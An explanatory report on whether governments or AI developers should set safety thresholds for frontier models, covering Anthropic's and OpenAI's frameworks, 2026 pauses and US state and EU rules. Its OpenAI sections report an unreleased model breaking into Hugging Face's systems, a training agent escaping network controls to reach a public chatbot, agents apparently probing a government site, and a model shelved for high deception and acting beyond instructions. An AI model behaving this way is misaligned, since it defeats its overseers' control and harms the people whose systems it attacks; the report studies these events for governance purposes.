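# Government-set versus developer-set thresholds for AI evaluation and safety requirements

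## What an AI safety threshold is and who can set it

An AI safety threshold is a point, set in advance, beyond which an AI model must receive stricter treatment, such as more testing, tighter security, limits on who may use it, or no release at all. Thresholds matter mainly for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Developers, the companies that train these models, currently set most of the thresholds themselves. People disagree about whether developers, a national regulator, or an international body should decide when a model is dangerous enough to need stricter treatment and what that treatment should be.

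### The links of a threshold rule

Each of those decisions involves several smaller ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose the feared harm is an attack with a biological weapon that kills more than a thousand people. Somebody must set a risk threshold, which is the highest probability of a given harm that a society or a company will accept. In this example, a new AI model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the chance of such an attack in any year.

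Nobody can measure that number directly from an AI model. A risk model links it to the AI model's abilities by mapping the steps that lead from an ability to the harm. Suppose ten groups worldwide attempt an attack each year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI. Their combined risk is about 1 in 10,000 a year. An AI model that doubled every group's chance would add another 1 in 10,000 and use up the whole allowance. The rule's capability threshold, which is the described ability that triggers stricter safeguards, is therefore the ability to double a novice's chance of success.

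*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then deriving from that which abilities count as dangerous. Developers at the time mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and focused less on how likely that was. This can make capability thresholds too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model and society may have improved its defences.

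The evaluation, which comes next, is the test that measures what the model can do. Testers can't let novices build a real weapon, so they have to use a substitute task. For example, volunteers with no laboratory training might attempt a series of harmless procedures, with half the volunteers using the model and half using only a search engine. The test cutoff is the result that counts as reaching the capability threshold. A careful tester would set it below a doubling of the success rate of the group without the model, say at one and a half times that rate, because the test may have missed some of the model's abilities.

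If the model crosses the cutoff, the rule requires a safeguard, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. If the filter prevents nine of the ten groups from getting the model's help, the added risk falls to 1 in 100,000, well within the allowance. The last step is to decide whether to train the model further, use it inside the company, or release it. In the example, the developer might offer the filtered model through its own service but withhold the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone who had them could remove the filter.

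A different body could settle each of these points. Legislatures in California and New York have already named the harm by defining "catastrophic risk" in statute. The Future of Privacy Forum's analysis *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that these laws count only deaths, injuries or damage from a "single incident", a condition that a federal draft leaves out. Koessler and her co-authors regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the acceptable level of risk, because the choice involves weighing harms and benefits for everyone. A scientific standards body could translate that level into a capability threshold. A government laboratory such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, could run the test. The developer, who knows the system best, could choose the filter, and a licensing office could still make the final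 decision on release.

Government and developers can each set part of a threshold, but whoever sets the cutoff controls much of the rule. Suppose lawmakers define the harm and the 1 in 10,000 limit, but let the developer choose the cutoff, and the developer sets it at triple the unaided success rate. A model just under that cutoff could add nearly 2 in 10,000, almost twice the official limit, and still pass.

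### What compute, capability and risk thresholds measure

An entry threshold determines which models or companies a rule covers. Lawmakers often set it as a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ operations, and its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked, set a threshold ten times higher and mainly required developers to report to the government.

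Compute is a practical basis for a threshold because developers can measure it, and can forecast it before training begins, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do. But it is a poor measure of danger. More compute has tended to bring more capability, and more capability can bring more risk, but neither relationship is reliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body of large developers, warns that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. Better data and training methods also let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so a fixed threshold becomes a worse guide to capability over time.

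Where to set a compute threshold is also a judgement. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares the options as of early that year. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations was above the frontier, where new abilities are hard to predict. Models at the frontier, around 10²⁵, might already have dangerous abilities. A threshold of 10²⁴ would be the most cautious but might burden developers needlessly. All three of these works treat compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look.

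Some rules also set a revenue threshold. The federal draft that FPF examined covers only developers with more than $50 million in gross revenue, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify "large" frontier developers. Revenue is easy to check, and a revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork, but revenue carries no information about the model.

Capability thresholds are more directly tied to harm, and testers can check them, at least roughly. They have become the usual kind in frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers publish their thresholds, evaluations and safeguards. But tests of ability don't measure the risk factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it, how easily they can get it and how well society has prepared. A company may also unknowingly tolerate far more risk from one ability than from another, because there is no common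 unit for comparing "can help a novice with a pathogen" with "can break into a power grid".

Risk thresholds supply that unit. When the limit is in expected deaths or dollars, a developer can compare biological and cyber risks and focus its effort where it does the most good. Setting the limit beforehand also makes it harder for a company to finish a model and then decide that the risk is acceptable after all. But AI risks are hard to estimate. US aviation rules can limit failures that prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight-hours because engineers have long records and understand how aircraft fail. The ten groups and the 1 in 100,000 in the example above were made up, and a real regulator would have little better evidence for its figures. If there were actually thirty groups, the same AI model would exceed the limit threefold. A numerical limit also gives developers a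 reason to produce low estimates.

For now, Koessler and colleagues would use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions about models. The Frontier Model Forum takes nearly the same position, calling capability thresholds "an effective compromise". Its members have an obvious interest in the kind of threshold they already write for themselves, but the agreement of researchers outside the companies gives the position some weight. The Forum also describes a newer variant, the outcome threshold, which Meta has used. The developer lists intolerable outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them, then tests whether its model would uniquely enable one of those scenarios.

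### Three styles of regulation

How much a government must know depends on how it regulates. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by the stage at which the state steps in. A regulator can prescribe the measure, in the example by ordering every developer to install a specified filter. It can prescribe the result, by requiring that each developer add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the risk, by whatever means. Or it can require each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and follow that plan, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation.

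Their clearest example is meat inspection. Inspectors in US plants used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require each plant to identify the points in its process where it could remove or reduce a hazard, and to set a critical limit for each point. The plant chooses these limits without needing advance approval, but inspectors may read its plan and records and take their own samples. They can find the plant in violation if the plan is inadequate or the plant ships contaminated meat. A frontier safety framework is similar to the plant's plan, and its test cutoffs serve the same purpose as the critical limits.

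Coglianese and Lazer expect this style of regulation to work best where firms differ greatly and the regulator can't easily monitor the results that matter. Frontier AI fits the second condition well, since judging a safeguard by its results would mean waiting for attacks. It fits the first less well because only a handful of companies train these models, and they do it in broadly similar ways. Checking a developer's plan is also harder than checking a meat plant's, where an inspector can test the product. The AI regulator needs access to the model, skilled staff and a useful test.

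The same choice can be described as one between broad principles ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") and specific rules ("follow this test protocol"). *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) treats these as the ends of a spectrum and notes that each requirement can fall at a different point between them. Specific rules are easier to enforce and give developers certainty, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. The chapter recommends starting mostly with principles under close supervision, building up expertise in government, and adding rules as knowledge improves.

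That advice depends on assumptions stated in the chapter, including that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, that their incentives nevertheless diverge from the public interest, and that regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. Anyone who rejects these assumptions has reason to want more rules sooner. The last assumption is the most likely to change, because governments can hire people and gain access to models.

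### From a licensing proposal to the Seoul commitments

Much of the present debate goes back to a white paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), whose 24 contributors came from universities, think tanks and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Frontier AI Regulation* starts from three difficulties. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, sometimes after release, when users find new ways to prompt a model or connect it to other tools. Developers cannot reliably stop misuse of a model once it is in wide use. Models also spread through open publication, imitation or theft.

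They argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough. They proposed that experts, companies and public representatives develop safety standards together, that regulators monitor companies through reporting and audits, and that the state ensure developers comply. The steps they described for compliance were voluntary certification, then an authority that could fine offenders, then a licence to release a model and perhaps a licence to develop one. The reasons for licensing development were that thieves can steal a model before release and that companies already use unreleased models internally.

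The proposal's contributors thought licences were warranted only for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to large-scale harm and milder approaches looked inadequate. This was more cautious than the proposal's reputation as a call for licensing might suggest. They worried that early rules would freeze immature practices, burden small firms and strengthen incumbents, and that the industry would gain influence over a regulator that lacked expertise. They also admitted that there was not yet a robust set of tests for dangerous abilities. Without one, a licensing office would have had little basis for its decisions.

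Governments took a softer approach in May 2024, when 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and China's Zhipu.ai, signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived in AGORA, commits each company to publishing a safety framework with thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless the company reduces them. Each company would also explain how it chose the thresholds and take input from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate". It would not develop or release a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the thresholds.

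Under that last promise, the company defines the threshold, picks the safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is low enough, while outsiders only advise, so the promise is less like a ban than it sounds. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Lawmakers have since built on the company route. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly called for licensing, and reports signs of a later consensus on having developers adopt and publish safety frameworks.

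### From company policy to licensing

Existing and proposed arrangements form a rough scale, starting with a policy that a developer writes, applies and may change on its own. The next step up is a promise made to a government, like those at Seoul or the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signatories agreed to set up internal controls, have an outside auditor assess them and give the results to a board committee. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies are to hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary, set no deadline for the auditors to finish and leave each company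 in control of its own standards.

Further up the scale, the law requires a developer to have a plan. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) compares the laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports. These laws put developers in a position close to the meat plant's.

Above that, the state begins to judge the model itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress in early December 2026, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to independent verification organisations, which are separate from both the developer and the government. The SAFE AI Act would have the government write the standards and place its own evaluators inside the companies.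 The MONITOR Act would create full licensing, under which no advanced model could be released without approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford nevertheless rank SAFE as the strongest of the three. A licence gives the state the final decision, while SAFE would also put it in charge of the standards and the testing.

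## How AI developers set and revise their own thresholds

The developer's own policy is the lowest point on that scale. Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar documents. Some laws now require a framework, but they leave most of its contents to the company. How developers have kept, eased and rewritten their promises is therefore good evidence of how reliable those promises are.

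### How a framework works inside a company

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares the published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds nine recurring parts. These include thresholds, safeguards, a schedule for evaluations, conditions for halting development, oversight and a procedure for updating the policy. METR also notes that each company takes its own approach to risk, so two frameworks with the same outline can have different requirements.

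An AI developer's own staff write the document that sets its thresholds. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky led the work on the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy adopted in February 2026. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes. The board then consulted the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that appoints some of its directors, and approved the changes without needing a regulator's agreement.

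The document then sets thresholds and specifies what the developer must do when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for each kind of harm it tracks. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches "Critical", the safeguards must be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

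Developers' own employees run most of the evaluations, sometimes with outside experts. Companies generally say they intend to draw out a model's full abilities, because careless testing makes a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is. Doing so is difficult, and Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts.

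The developer must then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects its advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. Anthropic lets staff report suspected violations anonymously and has an outside party check each year that it followed its main procedures. That check does not cover whether the thresholds are in the right place.

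OpenAI went through these steps in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. Its framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded on 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. It announced the result the next day, tightened the model's access to networks and tools, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI presented the slowdown as required by its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model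 citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that it had rated the model Critical, the first time it had given any model that rating. It released a version of Astra by the end of the month. The threshold affected what OpenAI did, even before the company was certain that the model had crossed it. But crossing the threshold only changed the conditions for release, and OpenAI decided for itself when it had met them.

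### One danger in three frameworks

Companies can treat the same ability very differently. The table compares how three of them deal with cyberattacks. The Anthropic column covers Version 3.0 of its policy, and the Google DeepMind column covers the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
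|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold for cyber ability | None | High: the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations. Critical: it attacks well-defended systems without human help | The model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Before release | No requirement tied to cyber ability | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | A written safety argument that a company governance body accepts |
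| During development | No requirement tied to cyber ability | At Critical, safeguards even if no release is planned | Security controls against theft of the weights |

The gap in the first column appears deliberate. Williams and Freund note that earlier versions of Anthropic's policy kept cyber operations under "active assessment" without making them a formal category, and that Version 3.0 removed the references without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may consider such attacks unlikely to be catastrophic. The changes listed in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) do not include a cyber threshold either. If Anthropic had built Astra, the model's hacking ability would not have triggered any required safeguards under its policy, though Anthropic could have added some voluntarily.

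The other two thresholds also require different kinds of evidence. Testers can check OpenAI's Critical threshold fairly directly by counting the working attacks a model produces, although they must still decide what "many" and "hardened" mean. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on an estimate of added harm, which requires assumptions about who would use the model and against whom. To allow for error, the company sets an earlier "alert threshold" in its tests, meant to give warning before a model reaches the critical level.

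The three companies' thresholds differ most on cyber risk. All three have thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, and the lower one in each case concerns serious help to people with limited skills or resources. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* treats it as normal for frameworks to cover only selected kinds of risk. That is reasonable, since no company can test for everything, but it lets a developer avoid a threshold by leaving a subject out.

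Matteo Pistillo proposed a partial remedy in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025). He wants frameworks to track "precursory capabilities", the smaller abilities that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For a cyberattack, these might include finding a flaw, writing code that exploits it and moving through a network unnoticed. Standards bodies would draw up a common list that every framework could refer to. Companies would also commit to writing safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough) at set points in development and deployment, and would use them to revise their frameworks. Pistillo's plan would make frameworks easier to compare and give developers earlier warning, but developers would still decide how much risk to accept.

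### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first Responsible Scaling Policy consisted of if-then rules. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). If a model gained a specified ability, such as giving real help with a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply the next level of safeguards, or pause if it could not do so in time. Version 2.2, from May 2025, still presented the policy as a promise not to train or release a model able to cause a catastrophe without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

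Anthropic (2026) later wrote that it had hoped its staff would build safeguards sooner if the policy made them a condition for launch, and that rivals would copy the policy. When a model reached a threshold, Anthropic hoped the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. It also hoped governments would be ready to help by the time models reached the highest levels, where no company could provide the necessary protection alone.

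The first two hopes largely came true. To meet its own standard for chemical and biological risks, Anthropic built increasingly accurate filters for its models' inputs and outputs, and in May 2025 it activated the third level of safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first policy. These results are an achievement for a voluntary document and count against the view that such documents are only publicity.

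Anthropic also eased some of its requirements. According to its record of changes, in 2024 it completed a round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed tests. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin that the policy required, because its methods could not give confident forecasts of that kind, and it noted this in the next version. Anthropic judged these 2024 lapses to be of minimal risk. In May 2025, the same month it activated the third level, it amended a footnote so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic disclosed all of these lapses and changes itself.

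Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a much larger revision. Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause, and divided its safeguards into two lists. The first contains what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do, such as maintaining at least its third level of protection against chemical and biological misuse. The second contains recommendations for the whole industry, such as that every developer, at certain thresholds, should be able to make a strong argument that its model will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. Anthropic had previously committed to protecting the weights of its more capable models against theft by states, but that protection is now only on the second list.

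Anthropic gave several reasons for revising its thresholds. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available before such studies ended. Governments had moved slowly, and political priorities had shifted towards competitiveness. Some of the planned safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which judged that meeting the highest of RAND's security levels is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

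Anthropic also argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. This is a serious argument, but it applies to any framework whose author both takes the measurement and bears the consequences. Using an outside evaluator would solve much of the problem while keeping the threshold.

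Anthropic replaced its promise to pause with two kinds of public document. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the overall risk from its models, including some used only internally, and explains why it decided to go ahead. It also keeps a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it sets for itself and calls ambitious but not binding. One goal was to build a system that could find ways around its biological and chemical filters at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme. Anthropic made the comparison itself and recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* that it met the goal in October 2026, almost three months early.

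One change in Version 3.0 seems especially tied to the models Anthropic was building at the time. Under the old policy, a model crossed a threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Anthropic then had to write an "affirmative case" explaining how it had reduced the risk that the model would pursue its own goals. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and involved more subjective judgement than the company liked.

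Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with one that applies to a model that can compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Reaching the new threshold no longer commits Anthropic to making an affirmative case. Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its newer models, which cover some of the same issues. But if someone else had controlled the threshold, Anthropic would have had to meet its requirements or ask for a change.

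Later revisions were smaller, and some tightened the policy. Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and the company's policy page, last updated on 2 December, still lists it as current.

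### Whether a promise that its author can rewrite is binding

Critics of Version 3.0 complained that Anthropic had made its promise look firmer than it was. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, replied that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned in the text that it might drop key commitments if competitors did not make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got a different impression. His reply is a fair defence against the charge of bad faith, but it largely confirms the critics' view that the promise was not binding.

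Williams and Freund first viewed the change negatively but became more favourable as they studied it. They compare three options Anthropic had. It could have kept the promise and paused, and fallen behind as a result. It could have kept the promise and used the exception for competitors' behaviour when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little risk. Or it could drop the promise openly and explain why. They prefer the third option because they had always thought a pause unlikely, and they stress that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard.

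Williams and Freund also see losses. Without the promise, they argue, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because a Risk Report that admits high risk will not cause the alarm that a broken promise or a sudden halt would have. Other companies may copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reports. Outside review of the reports is required only in narrow circumstances, so Anthropic still mostly evaluates its own work. They also argue that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation that applies to everyone.

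Their preference for honesty is persuasive as a judgement on Anthropic's choice in 2026, but weaker as a defence of the arrangement, because the public that relied on the 2023 promise had no say in whether it continued. The promise made backing out harder only because Anthropic had to explain itself in public and take the criticism, which it was willing to do.

### OpenAI's pauses and new rules

OpenAI's changes in 2026 followed a series of internal failures. During testing that summer, one of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's chief scientist said the company had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then said that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023,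 no longer fitted the systems it was building.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold and made monitoring compulsory whenever its more capable models train or take tests with tools. If the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring requires additional computing power equal to about 20 per cent of that used by the activity being monitored.

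A second pause followed in September. An AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network controls and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then suspended all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested the system further. Training restarted on 1 October after eleven days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that the company expects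 to have to pause again.

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed a high level of deception and went beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI gave up the launch on the eve of its annual developer conference, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic. The decision therefore seems to have been more than a gesture, although OpenAI plans to build later versions on the same underlying model.

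Here a company's own standard clearly did hold it back. Jain's reasons concerned how the model behaved, so the standard was not one of the High or Critical thresholds, which describe what a model can do. The standard appears to have been internal, and outsiders could not have predicted from the framework that this model would fail it, or checked whether the next one deserved to pass.

Since then OpenAI has written down more of its rules. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but acknowledges that these cannot yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public, with safeguards for each stage and a review before a model moves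 to the next. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. These rules address a weakness of the older frameworks, which concentrated on release and paid less attention to what a model might do inside the company before then.

OpenAI can also reorganise the staff who apply its rules, and a framework's value depends on the people who carry out its tests. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that the company disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Outsiders have no good way to check which account is correct.

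Anthropic also paused at the end of November, suspending the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up, as Eadicicco reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). It had removed its promise to pause nine months earlier, so a developer can evidently pause without having promised to. But a written promise lets people outside the company know beforehand what should make it stop, and object if it carries on.

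### The case for leaving thresholds to developers

Developers have better information about their models than anyone else. They hold the weights and training records, and they can test a model months before a regulator learns of it. OpenAI detected the September breach by monitoring its own training run, and it knew which assumption in its safety case had failed. A government office writing the network rules from outside might well have made the same assumption and discovered the mistake later, if at all.

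Developers can also act faster than most legislatures could. OpenAI placed new restrictions on the use of Astra within days of surprising test results. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and at least one of them corrected, within weeks, wording that readers had misunderstood. A company can also go further than the law. OpenAI addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it can use the Preparedness Framework to cover practices that no statute requires.

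Events in 2026 showed the limits of both advantages. OpenAI misjudged the model that broke into Hugging Face, even though it had built that model. Outsiders have also found problems. The evaluation group Transluce reported that agents which appeared to come from OpenAI had tried to hack a US Department of Education website, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute found that in simulations the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than its predecessors. Developers' superior knowledge is a good reason to let them design tests and safeguards, but also a reason to give outside testers more access, so that the knowledge is not confined to one company.

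Developers' ability to change their own rules quickly is useful only if the changes improve safety. The same freedom let OpenAI tighten its controls within days and let Anthropic retire a research threshold as its models approached it.

In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) accepts that OpenAI made the right decision about GPT-6.1 but objects that the decision was left to OpenAI. The company had a strong financial reason to release the model, and its competitors had an equally strong reason to take advantage of the delay. Jackson worries most about the firms that are behind, which have more to gain from ignoring a safety concern. OpenAI's decision in September did not restrain them, because a framework covers only the company that wrote it. The public's protection therefore depends on the least careful developer able to build a dangerous model.

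## Laws that require developers to set thresholds

Three US states and the European Union have tried to reduce that dependence by making frameworks compulsory. The legislature decides which companies and harms the law covers. Each company then writes its own thresholds and is legally required to follow them, whereas before it could break such a promise without legal consequences.

### California's SB 53

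California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) was the first of the state laws. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and SB 1047, a broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024.

*California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Because compute figures go out of date, the state's Department of Technology must advise every year from 2027 on whether to change these definitions, but it cannot change them itself.

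A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. Harm from information that people could easily find elsewhere does not count, nor does a fall in share value.

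This definition sets how severe the harm must be but gives no numerical probability. In the hypothetical biological weapon example, California would define the harm, but the developer would still choose the 1-in-10,000 limit, the capability threshold and the test cutoff.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One is the thresholds it uses to identify models that could pose a catastrophic risk. Others include safeguards, outside assessment, the security of unreleased weights, and the risk that a model used inside the company will evade human oversight. The developer must also describe how it incorporates national and international standards, but the law does not require it to follow any of them.

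When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It may redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or violations to the Attorney General, and the company may not punish them for doing so.

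Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category. A developer can incur a penalty by failing to publish a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework.

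The law does not let any official approve a framework, change a threshold, order a test or stop a release. The Attorney General could argue that a framework that omits one of the ten subjects does not comply, but would find it much harder to challenge one that covers all ten badly. The bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier draft required companies to describe their testing procedures "in specific detail" and, from 2030, to hire an independent auditor every year. Legislators removed both requirements.

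### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act follow the same template. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely tracking the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let a court judge the model itself. The amended act dropped that rule. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee them.

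Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Its main addition is an audit requirement that California had dropped. Large developers must hire an independent party each year to check their compliance, which no other state requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the audits begin in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect, and that fines rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

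According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimate that the three states account for about 40 per cent of the US AI market. A company that sells in all three has little reason to write three frameworks. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis of a de facto national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism". Congress could still override the state laws.

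### The European code of practice

The European Union also lets developers write their own thresholds but gives the regulator more power over them. The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting those duties.

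As in California, a signatory writes its own framework, but the code specifies the contents more precisely. The framework must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company defines measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. The company must also explain why its criteria keep the risk acceptable, and include a safety margin. It may continue developing or releasing the model only if it finds the risk acceptable.

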